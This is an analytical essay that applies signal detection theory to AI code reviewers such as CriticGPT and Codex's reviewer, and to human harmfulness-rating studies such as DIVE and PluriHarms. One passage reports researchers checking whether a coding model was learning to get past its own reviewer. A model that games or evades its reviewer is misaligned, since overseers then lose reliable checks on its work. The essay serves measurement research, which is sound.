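A larger modifier favours reviews with more comments. Across the four settings the researchers used, CriticGPT's reviews averaged between two and five quoted passages. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

The modifier therefore works much like a rater's criterion, and changing it moves the critic along one curve of bugs found against bugs invented. A critic with better discrimination would have a higher curve. To distinguish a change in criterion from better discrimination, we need to know how both bugs found and bugs invented changed.

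| Comparison | Bugs found | False alarms | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT, longer reviews against shorter | More | More | Same curve |
| CriticGPT without search against the released ChatGPT, natural bugs | Sometimes fewer | Fewer | Could be either |
| CriticGPT without search against a ChatGPT with similar amounts of training, natural bugs | More | Fewer for each bug found | Higher curve |
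| Team against CriticGPT alone | About the same | Fewer | Higher curve |
| Team against a person alone | More | More | Could be either |

The comparison with a similarly trained ChatGPT is the best evidence that the critic's training improved discrimination. A reviewer who lowers the threshold for commenting finds more bugs, but normally a smaller share of the comments are correct because the added ones are more doubtful. CriticGPT found more bugs than the similarly trained ChatGPT, and a larger share of its comments were correct. Its comparison with the released ChatGPT is harder to interpret because, as McAleese and colleagues note, CriticGPT was more cautious and had received less training.

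The teams' reviews improved on CriticGPT's and were about as complete, so the contractors must have removed mostly bad comments. Deleting comments at random would also have shortened the reviews, but it would have lost real bugs along with the invented ones.

It's less clear that the critic improved the contractors' discrimination. With its help they found more bugs but also made more false claims, as would happen if they had just become more willing to comment. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results first to their shorter reviews, and only then to gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Asking them to list every suspicion might have closed some of the gap without any AI. Contractors working alone were never asked to do this, so their trade-off between bugs found and false claims is unknown.

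Another experiment tested whether critiques helped people find faults in answers that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT reviewed a large number of these answers, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious one. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more faults, and a convincing false critique could also have lowered some ratings. To measure discrimination, the researchers would also have needed to show people false critiques of sound answers.

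The study includes one direct test of whether a critic makes people more accurate. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. The critiques did not help significantly in this forced choice, where being more suspicious of code in general can't raise accuracy. This limits the claim that critics help people judge code, though the critic was an early version without the search procedure, and the contractors could not run the programs, unlike Wen's student raters in their own time-limited task.

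### Reviewers since CriticGPT

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding system, Codex. The researchers could make it comment more or less by changing its instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. When GPT-5 had access to the whole code repository and could run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. This put it on a higher curve of bugs found against false alarms, probably because many apparent bugs can be confirmed or dismissed only by looking at other files. Further training for code review improved it again.

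Newer models find considerably more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on pull requests (proposed code changes) and counted a bug as caught if it was among an agent's top five findings. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6. This improvement is good evidence of better discrimination, because the limit of five findings prevents a model from raising its score by listing 20 suspicions. The order of the findings was also informative, since 89% of the bugs the agents found at all were in the top three.

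The same benchmark calculates that people and the best agent would together find 82.1% of the bugs, but it did not test them working together. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half came to light afterwards, so people score 50% by construction. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The combined figure assumes that people would accept every correct finding, and it leaves out the false alarms they would have to read. Two reviewers' merged lists always contain at least as many bugs as either list alone, even if one reviewer comments at random.

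Bug-finding rates vary widely between benchmarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), with 584 test cases built from reported software issues, found that the strongest of eight review agents detected about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The benchmark also measures what share of an agent's comments a developer could act on, so an agent that comments on everything doesn't automatically score well. Its predecessor, *CR-Bench* (2026), found a trade-off in which agents either missed serious bugs or buried them in unhelpful comments.

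### Counting what a reviewer left alone

We can't calculate d' for these reviewers in open-ended review because it depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate can be calculated if the number of bugs is known. But calculating the false-alarm rate requires the number of places where the reviewer could have raised a false alarm, and nobody can count these. A false comment might concern a line, a variable, the interaction of two functions, or something the reviewer thinks is missing.

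Suppose a program has four bugs, and a reviewer finds three of them but also reports two that don't exist. The reviewer's false-alarm rate depends on how many bug-free places we decide the program contains.

| Sound places assumed | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 1% | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 3.76 | 1.21 |

The same review can look good or nearly perfect, and mildly or extremely reluctant to comment.

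One solution is to judge whole blocks of code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) reports that up to 24.8% of correct code blocks received incorrect suggestions. This is a proper false-alarm rate because researchers can count the correct blocks. But under this scoring, a reviewer who flags a faulty block for an imaginary reason still gets a hit. A critic can also find the bug in a program that a classifier misjudges as a whole. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

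Radiologists face the same difficulty, since an X-ray may contain several tumours or none, and a reader can mark any spot on it. Bunch and colleagues proposed a solution in 1977, according to *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online book by Dev Chakraborty. The free-response ROC curve, or FROC curve, plots

- the number of errors found divided by the number of errors present, on the vertical axis
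- the number of false alarms divided by the number of documents, on the horizontal axis.

The researcher knows the denominators. As Chakraborty explains in *Empirical plots from FROC data*, the researcher can observe a missed tumour, having known it was there, but can't observe a suspicious spot that the reader considered and rightly left unmarked. Researchers trace the curve using the confidence rating for each mark, as they do for an ordinary ROC curve. The reviewer above, who found three of four bugs and made two false comments in one program, is at 75% of bugs found and 2.0 false comments per program.

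This curve needs more care than an ordinary ROC curve because its horizontal axis has no upper limit. Chakraborty warns against using the area under it. If we draw a straight line from the origin to each reviewer's result and stop there, a reviewer who finds 90% of errors with 0.1 false alarms per document has an area of about 0.05, while a far worse reviewer who finds 50% with 2 false alarms per document has an area of 0.5. His preferred alternatives replace the horizontal axis with the share of error-free documents that receive at least one false mark, which can't exceed 1. Using them for code would require some programs without bugs, and the two sets on which McAleese and colleagues report their results contained none.

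Real data showed that human readers stop marking an image when nothing else looks suspicious, although Chakraborty once expected them to fill it with marks as their thresholds fell. OpenAI's search procedure makes an AI critic start another comment, so the critic's curve may continue far to the right even when few real bugs are left to find.

### Precision and prevalence

Studies of review software more often report precision, the share of comments that are correct. Precision also avoids counting the places where the reviewer made no comment, but it depends on how many bugs the code contains. For example, a reviewer that finds 80% of bugs and makes one false comment for every two programs will have lower precision on code with fewer bugs.

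| Bugs in 100 programs | Bugs found | False comments | Position on the FROC curve | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 80%, 0.5 per program | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 80%, 0.5 per program | 14% |

A critic tested only on code with known bugs will look more precise than it would on ordinary code. If false comments are as common in clean programs as in buggy ones, this difference doesn't reflect any change in the critic.

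Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 53% of the Codex reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those written entirely by Codex. They were looking for signs that the model was learning to get past its own reviewer, and concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective. But if we treat a change as a sign that the comment was correct, about a quarter fewer bugs in Codex's pull requests would produce this drop even with an equally good reviewer. The drop could also occur because Codex's bugs were harder to find. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many bugs the reviewer missed in each group. Authors may also act on wrong comments and ignore right ones, so these percentages only approximate precision.

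Precision is still what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to read a comment. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to have a positive expected value, which they write as the chance that it is correct times the cost saved, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. With p for the chance that it is correct, S for the saving, V for the cost of checking and A for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth showing when

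p > (V + A) / (S + A).

If a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would take only 15 minutes to fix, the chance must be at least 60%. This applies the optimal criterion to one comment at a time. The criterion also explains why a critic should be more cautious about commenting when bugs are rare. Chakraborty's chapter *Empirical plots* notes that expert readers leave about 80% of healthy mammograms unmarked, because disease is rare and marking more freely would lead to too many healthy people being recalled.

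Trębacz and colleagues want a deployed reviewer to favour precision, because developers stop using one that is often wrong. But they prefer a reviewer to catch as many errors as possible when it scores a model's code during training, because no person has to read the false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between bugs found and false alarms would produce the best training data when people use the critiques. Testing each balance would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which they considered too expensive.

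### Four errors in twenty statements

A test designer can make d' usable again by setting in advance what people will judge. In the checking tests that Peh and colleagues propose, the candidate gets an AI's draft with known numbers of unsupported and true statements, and corrects whatever seems wrong. The examiner can then count every true statement left alone as a correct rejection.

Take a draft of 20 statements, 4 of them false. A careful checker corrects 3 of the errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 16 true statements. A suspicious checker corrects all 4 errors but also changes 8 true statements. With the log-linear correction, the careful checker's hit rate is 3.5/5, or 0.70, and the false-alarm rate is 2.5/17, or 0.147, so

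d' = z(0.70) − z(0.147) = 0.52 + 1.05 = 1.57

c = −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.05) = 0.26.

| Checker | Errors corrected | True statements changed | Precision | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 of 4 | 2 of 16 | 60% | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Suspicious | 4 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 33% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

An examiner who counted only corrected errors would rank the suspicious checker first. Peh and colleagues mark catching errors and leaving correct content alone as separate objectives, and a candidate must meet both to pass.

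One draft is too short to compare two people, though. The 95% margin on the careful checker's d' is roughly ±1.5, mostly because the draft has only four errors, and five such drafts would reduce it to about ±0.7. The correction also distorts d' when true statements far outnumber false ones. A person who changed nothing would get a d' of 0.61 instead of zero, because adding half a hit to 4 errors raises the hit rate more than adding half a false alarm to 16 true statements raises the false-alarm rate. Equal numbers of true and false statements would remove this advantage, but a candidate who expects half the statements to be false may be more suspicious than they would be at work.

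The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. CriticGPT learned to overlook many kinds of bug that were rarely inserted, and a person who practises on planted errors might do the same. Peh and colleagues base their planted errors on types that are common in AI-written summaries, such as unsupported additions. They use a program to insert the errors after the AI has written its draft, because the model refused to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials.

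The evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, and the researchers work for an institute that is developing the test commercially. In the simulations, when the researchers gave the model a draft containing errors together with its source, it corrected all the errors in every run. Candidates who can paste both into an AI may therefore get a high d' without checking anything themselves.

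## Harmfulness ratings: strictness, severity and the lack of an agreed truth

Researchers can plant errors in a test to create a reference answer that candidates can't reasonably dispute, but they can't plant harms in the same way. Two careful people can notice the same things in an image and still disagree about whether it is harmful, and there may be no expert whose verdict should settle it. Researchers still have to choose a reference answer to calculate hit and false-alarm rates, and their choice affects which raters look skilled and which look biased.

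Signal detection theory can still describe how one person reaches a verdict. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applied it to people who label posts as bullying. According to the paper, the method will misplace a labeller's threshold if the evidence falls into three clusters instead of two.

### One scale, four cut-offs

In many harm studies, raters give a score, often from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Such a scale has four cut-offs, one between each pair of adjacent scores, and each cut-off is a criterion. As with confidence ratings, counting every score above a cut-off as a flag gives one point on the ROC curve.

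Suppose a cautious rater and a permissive rater both have a d' of 1.5 for telling harmful images from safe ones. The cautious rater's cut-offs are at −1, −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25, measured from the midpoint between the curves for safe and harmful images. The permissive rater's cut-offs are each 0.75 higher.

| Score | Cautious: harmful images, safe images | Permissive: harmful images, safe images |
|---|---|---|
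| 1 or more | 96%, 60% | 84%, 31% |
| 2 or more | 84%, 31% | 60%, 11% |
| 3 or more | 60%, 11% | 31%, 2% |
| 4 | 31%, 2% | 11%, 0.3% |

The permissive rater's first three rows repeat the cautious rater's last three, because both raters' points lie on the same curve, which has an AUC of 0.86. If both raters see the same evidence in every image, they rank the images identically, and the permissive rater usually scores them one point lower.

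Suppose a company treats a rating of 2 or more as "unsafe". On a set with equal numbers of harmful and safe images, the two raters disagree about 22% of the images, and the cautious rater is always the one who says "unsafe". If the company lowered the permissive rater's cut-off to 1, the disagreement would disappear without anyone being retrained, but the company would first have to know that the raters disagree about the cut-off and not about the images.

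### A thousand contested images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected scores of this kind for 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The images in their dataset, DIVE, came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. DIVE has 450 images in the bias category, 300 in sexually explicit content and 250 in violence.

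The 637 raters were recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain. They formed 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings. The "East Asian" group includes people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asians.

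Five trained raters following written safety guidelines had already judged every image in the challenge. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which these experts disagreed with each other or with the person who had submitted the image. The experts had split three to two on about 300 of the 1,000 images chosen. This selection makes DIVE useful for studying disagreement, but its raters will look less skilled, and less in agreement, than they would on an ordinary mixture with many clear cases.

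DIVE has two reference answers, the experts' verdicts and the crowd's. The experts' majority vote was "unsafe" for 24% of the images. Rastogi and colleagues took the crowd's verdicts as the reference and found that both the experts and two automated safety classifiers missed a large share of the images in the bias category that the crowd considered harmful. They suggest that current safety evaluations have blind spots in this category.

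A high miss rate could also mean that the experts saw the same stereotypes but had a higher cut-off for harm. The crowd ratings used as the reference leaned towards harm, because the researchers asked each crowd rater two harm questions and kept the higher score. If the experts were the reference instead, each of their misses would count as a false alarm by the crowd, and the same data would suggest that the crowd was oversensitive.

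### Mishra's two measures

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used both the expert and crowd references to measure how well people's scores follow the severity of a harm. For the expert reference, they entered each expert's safe or unsafe verdict separately. For the crowd reference, they left out the group under evaluation and converted everyone else's scores into verdicts, setting the lowest score that counted as unsafe at 1, 2, 3 and then 4. They averaged the results across the four cutoffs.

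Write S for a rater's score, K for the top of the scale, and U for the reference, with U = 1 for unsafe and U = 0 for safe. The first measure, Monotonic Precision Area (MPA), asks whether each step up the scale makes it more likely that the reference says "unsafe". Let Precision(s) be the share of images with a score of exactly s that the reference calls unsafe. For each score, the calculation goes through the lower scores and adds up how far its precision exceeds the highest precision reached by that point:

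Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max(Precision(0), …, Precision(i))], summed over i from 0 to s − 1.

MPA is the sum of Y(s) over all scores, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Mishra and colleagues set negative results to zero and skip scores the rater never used.

The second measure, Weighted Recall Area (WRA), asks whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones:

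WRA = Σ P(S < s | U = 0) × P(S = s | U = 1), summed over all scores s.

Each term is the chance that an unsafe image scores s while a safe one scores less. Their sum is therefore the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe image scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. The AUC is this chance plus half the chance of a tie. WRA gives no credit for ties, so its value for guessing depends on how the rater guesses. A rater who picks scores from 0 to 4 at random gets 0.40, and one who always answers 0 gets 0.

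### What the AUC leaves out

Mishra and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on the AUC alone. It is barely affected by how much of the scale a rater uses, and it can stay high even if the higher scores carry no extra information. They demonstrated the second problem with simulated raters who gave 0 to all images except severe ones, which they scored at random from 1 upwards. These raters had nearly the same AUC and WRA as normal raters, but a much lower MPA.

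The ROC curve shows why. The slope of its segment for a score s is P(S = s | U = 1) divided by P(S = s | U = 0). Multiplying this slope by the odds before rating that an image is unsafe gives the odds that an image with that score is unsafe. If images with higher scores are more likely to be unsafe, the curve is steepest at the bottom left and flattens as it rises. For the simulated raters, the segments for all scores above 0 have roughly the same slope and form a nearly straight line. This is visible in a plot of the curve but not in the area under it.

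In another simulation, Mishra and colleagues lowered some of the raters' scores. This time MPA barely changed, while WRA and the AUC fell. The researchers interpret the fall as a loss of discrimination. Some of it must be, because lowering only some of the scores changes their order. But a permissive rater also gives lower scores, and permissiveness should affect a measure of discrimination as little as possible.

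The two example raters show how much the cut-offs matter. The table adds two imaginary raters who never confuse a harmful image with a safe one, with half the images assumed to be harmful. The AUC is the area under straight lines joining the points on each curve, as it would be in a study.

| Rater | AUC | WRA | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Permissive | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
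| Perfect, uses all five scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect, uses only 0 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

The cautious and permissive raters rank the images identically, but both new measures score the cautious rater higher. The AUC does too, by a smaller margin, though a smooth curve fitted to the points would give both raters an AUC of 0.86. MPA is even less suitable for comparing skill, because a perfect rater who uses only the ends of the scale scores 0.17.

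This isn't a flaw if the aim is to find raters whose scores reflect fine distinctions, which is one use Mishra and colleagues intend. If someone only ever answers 0 or 4, a reward model can't learn from their scores which of two unsafe images is worse. But a low MPA doesn't establish that a person or group is worse at recognising harm.

### Which groups follow which reference

With the experts as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of the other groups. They separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, but their middle scores followed the experts' guidelines less closely. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that the experts called unsafe did not rise steadily between scores of 1 and 3. This could be because these raters use the middle of the scale differently or because they have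 a different view of which harms are moderate.

The Black groups had the lowest values on both measures when the crowd was the reference, but they did not stand out in this way when the experts were. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, and that the experts' guidelines may cover those harms better. Whether or not they are right, a general lack of skill among Black raters can't explain a result that depends so much on the reference.

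In a separate collection of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA against the rest of the crowd, while raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Young people were the most active age group on the websites the comments came from, so they may have understood the slang better. If so, their higher scores would reflect real discrimination, but only for comments of this kind.

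The results also differed between types of harm. Here the reference is again the experts' verdicts on the DIVE images.

| Raters | Sexual: MPA, WRA | Violent: MPA, WRA | Bias: MPA, WRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.31, 0.54 | 0.21, 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44, 0.65 | 0.26, 0.51 | 0.21, 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.52 |
| East Asian | 0.41, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.19, 0.51 |
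| Latinx | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.29, 0.55 | 0.21, 0.54 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that raters respond least to the severity of bias, which is harder to judge objectively. The MPA figures exaggerate the difference, because precision depends on prevalence. If only 10% of the images were harmful instead of half, the cautious rater's MPA would drop from 0.72 to 0.47 even if they judged images in the same way. Unsafe verdicts were probably rarer for bias, since the experts and both classifiers all rated only 4% of those images unsafe, compared with 8% of the violent images and 17% of the sexual ones. On WRA, which doesn't depend on prevalence, bias scores only slightly below violence, and sexual content scores well above both.

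The paper also reports that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias, and suggests that the guidelines may reflect their experiences. The evidence for Black raters is very weak. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of MPA and WRA, was 0.296, compared with 0.294 for White raters, and that difference is well within the published margin of ±0.01. Black raters also had the lowest WRA for bias of the five groups.

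No rater could have scored close to 1 on these images, because the experts disagreed about some of them. An image on which they split three to two counts as unsafe in three verdicts and safe in two. Based on the published splits, a rater who ranked the images exactly by how many experts judged them unsafe would reach an AUC of about 0.89 and a WRA of about 0.84.

### Harmful to whom?

The DIVE raters scored how harmful or offensive they found each image themselves, and how harmful or offensive they thought "any other people" would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues' *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that 79% of the raters gave higher average scores for others than for themselves. About 11% did the opposite, and the rest gave equal averages. For roughly a quarter of the raters, the average for others was more than half a point higher.

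| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The choice of question also affects how far apart the groups appear. Average scores differ between ethnic groups by up to 0.39 points for harm to self, but only 0.20 for harm to others. Rastogi and colleagues report that a Black rater's score exceeded a White rater's with a probability of 0.57 for harm to self and 0.53 for harm to others. These probabilities can be read like an AUC and correspond to shifts of about 0.25 and 0.11 standard deviations. Even the larger shift is small compared with the differences between individuals in the same group.

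Raising every score by the same amount would be a pure change of criterion. The averages are consistent with this but don't prove it, because Wang and colleagues don't report whether raters ranked the images in the same order on both questions. A rater might score a gory image the same on both questions and raise the score only for a stereotype that targets someone else. The phrase "any other people" is also vague, so one rater may imagine the average viewer and another the most sensitive one. Every rater answered both questions together, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

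Wang and colleagues tested whether the groups' answers depended on images that related to their own group. Women's scores for self and others were closer together than men's, and this difference hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 images that were sexual or about gender. The difference between White and other raters changed just as little when they removed 200 images about race and nationality. So the differences appear to be fairly general, and where people place their cut-offs explains this more easily than sensitivity to one subject does.

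The raters' comments show that some raters judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions stressed the image. Some raters also took a distorted face as a sign of pain or found it disturbing in itself, so the scores partly measured the quality of the image generator.

### The same request, rated 100 and 0

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves. They used ratings from Li, Mire and colleagues' *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the prompts in three pairs to be equivalent, and one prompt in each of the other four pairs to be clearly more harmful.

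In 47 of 281 comparisons (17%) on the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. In 31 of 392 comparisons (8%) on the other pairs, the less harmful prompt was rated more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to one about children abusing a cat for days and injuring it.

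Ghafouri and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that the rater had no real opinion, because no reasonable set of values would put the prompts in that order. But ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain how often they happened. On the equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons, or about 15% in each direction if neither prompt tended to score higher. Reversals of that size were about half as common when one prompt really was worse, so the raters could discriminate even though they were noisy.

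The paper also reports that inconsistent raters were more permissive, with average harm scores 13 points lower, and that removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The score gap is weaker evidence that permissive ratings are unreliable than it seems, because a rater who gives 100 to everything is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores near the top of the scale has little room to contradict themselves.

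The paper's broad count of inconsistencies is also doubtful. It includes 240 comparisons in which similar prompts scored at least 15 points apart. About 82 of these came from equivalent pairs and 31 were reversals, so most of the remaining 127 or so must be cases where the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected. If the same count was used to identify inconsistent raters, removing them would look like quality control, but it would discard some of the raters who made the finest distinctions and make the panel more cautious.

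### Raters who follow another rule

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the rules behind each person's verdicts. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by 123 people and by safety experts, and fitted a short list of rules to each person's answers. They then looked for rules that the experts did not share.

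Some people called even safe replies unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, apparently because they misunderstood that the task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the written policy did not clearly settle either case.

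All these people raise many false alarms when scored against the experts, so their measured criterion suggests that they are quick to flag. Asking them to be less suspicious would be the wrong remedy, because the first group needs clearer instructions and the others have found a gap in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues tested their method mainly on language models' verdicts, so the rules they infer for individual people are better treated as hypotheses to check.

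The findings in this section therefore belong to different parts of the theory, and some belong to none.

| Finding | What it concerns | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Women flag more images than men, including most of those that men flag (Rastogi) | Criterion | Two cut-offs on one ordering would produce this pattern |
| Most people give higher scores for harm to others (Wang) | Probably criterion | The scores rise, but the order of the images is unknown |
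| Equivalent prompts score far apart (Ghafouri) | Discrimination | Inconsistent ratings blur real differences in harm |
| The more harmful prompt scores lower (Ghafouri) | Discrimination | This assumes that the researchers' order is right |
| Some groups' middle scores follow the experts less closely (Mishra) | Unclear | Scale habits and a different order both lower MPA |
| Some people judge the user's message (Oesterling) | Neither | They are answering a different question |

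### Is a low cut-off a bias?

The main objection to this approach is that a cautious rater may have no bias to correct. The best cut-off for "unsafe" depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and for harm that is a moral judgment, so the ratings can't show which rater is right. If half the images are harmful, the cautious rater's cut-off is best for someone who considers a missed harm about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, while the permissive rater's is best for someone who considers a false alarm about twice as bad as a missed harm.

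Experience can also give people good reasons for their cut-offs. Someone who has often been the target of a stereotype may know better how much harm it does to let one through, while people whose posts moderators have wrongly removed may better understand the harm of a false alarm. If a company adjusts everyone's scores to the same average, it discards this knowledge along with any careless use of the scale.

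Signal detection theory separates a rater's cut-off from their ordering of the images, but it doesn't require anyone to discard the cut-off. An evaluator can keep each person's cut-off as a statement of where they would draw the line, and check only whether their scores order the images sensibly. Both raters in the example would pass this check, but a third who scored at random would fail it, even if that person's average matched everyone else's.

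Somebody still has to choose the product's cut-off, and it is better to do so openly. With majority voting, the mix of raters sets the cut-off implicitly. If an odd number of raters rank the images in the same order, the majority flags exactly the images that the rater with the middle cut-off would flag. Recruiting more cautious raters then changes the policy, even though the instructions stay the same.

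Not every cut-off reflects a moral view, though. The same people gave higher scores when the question was about others, so a cut-off depends partly on the wording. Tiredness or misreading the scale can also shift it. An evaluator who wants to preserve moral differences has to check that they persist when the question changes.

### When groups order the harms differently

The reply fails when people disagree about which harms are worse. Suppose a set has 25 images that are both violent and stereotyped, 25 that are only violent, 25 that are only stereotyped and 25 that are neither. One group considers the violent images harmful, another considers the stereotyped ones harmful, and both apply their views without error.

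If the first group's ratings are the reference, the second group flags 25 of the 50 harmful images and 25 of the 50 safe ones. Its d' and c are both zero, as if its members had tossed coins. An evaluator who allowed raters different cut-offs but excluded those with poor discrimination would remove the whole group, while believing that no moral view had been lost.

Showing the same images again would distinguish this group from people who answer at random, because its members would repeat their answers and agree with each other. DIVE contains a milder case. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, young Black raters agreed with each other at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24. A shared cut-off can also raise agreement within a group, so the difference doesn't prove that these raters order the images differently. But Black raters' scores also had lower rank correlations with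 those of most other groups, which is harder to explain by a different cut-off alone.

The clearest example is one image whose prompt involved a racial slur. Wang and colleagues report that every Black rater called it safe and every other rater called it unsafe. Black raters gave the highest average scores for harm to self, so a generally lower threshold for calling images unsafe would have made them more likely to flag this one.

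These differences seem to be real but usually modest. In Li and colleagues' data, the content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, and the raters' traits explained about 2%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores overall, as they would if they had a lower cut-off for calling something harmful. Some traits also affected how much weight people gave to particular harms, such as harm to children, which changes the order in which they rank items by harm, but these effects were small.

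Statistical models that adjust for each rater's leniency don't remove the difficulty. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses such a model to place comments on one severity scale. Mishra and colleagues object that, with a single scale, a group's different ordering of the comments counts as error. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which analyses comments scored with a model of this type, found that the wording associated with higher hate-speech ratings differed between white raters and other raters.

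Analysing each type of harm separately helps when people agree on the order within each type and disagree only on how the types compare. In the imaginary set, it would show that one group responds to violence and the other to stereotypes. It can't settle a disagreement about a single image, such as the one with the slur, and it doesn't determine whose ordering a product should follow.

Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the policy covers anything that any group considers harmful. This protects groups whose objections a majority vote would override, but it produces more false alarms by everyone else's standards. The added rules can only move a verdict towards unsafe, so the image that every Black rater called safe would still be labelled unsafe because other groups objected to it.

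## How to design and analyse a rating study

Factual errors are easier to study than harms because a careful check can usually settle whether an answer contains one. Suppose a company wants to know how well its raters find factual errors in a chatbot's answers, and what share of the answers are wrong. Most problems that can spoil the results arise before anyone computes d', from how the answers are chosen and what the raters know about them.

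### Choosing the answers and the task

The company should define the signal so narrowly that two careful checkers would nearly always agree on it. "Contains at least one false statement of fact" comes close, but raters are likely to apply different rules to "is unreliable". Two experts can then check every answer independently. The company should report results separately for the answers on which the experts disagree, because dropping them makes raters look more skilled than they will be at work.

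The set should include both correct and faulty answers that are otherwise alike. If the faulty answers came from an older model, raters could pick them out by style, and a high d' would measure how well people recognise that model. One solution is to have the same model answer each question many times and keep one correct and one faulty answer, with no rater seeing both. Planting errors also lets researchers know for certain which answers are faulty, but the errors should resemble the model's real ones.

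The yes/no task suits this company, because it needs to know how often raters will flag sound answers. Forced choice would suit a researcher who only wants to know whether people can tell the two kinds apart.

Raters should also state their confidence. A scale of six options from "surely sound" to "surely faulty", with no middle option, gives a yes/no verdict and five points on the ROC curve. Landy warns against fitting these points by ordinary linear regression, because both the hit rates and the false-alarm rates contain sampling error. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the d' and the cut-offs that make the observed ratings most probable.

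Raters can change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 pictures, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half to the second. At least two of them had passed the attention checks. Computing d' and c for each half would show whether these workers had become less careful or had moved their thresholds.

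Random order and hidden repeats help to catch drift in a rater's standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other 67. One annotator also called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, such drift shifts the overall rate but affects comparisons between groups of items much less. If a company rated its old model in March and its new one in June, drift could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

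### Hiding the source

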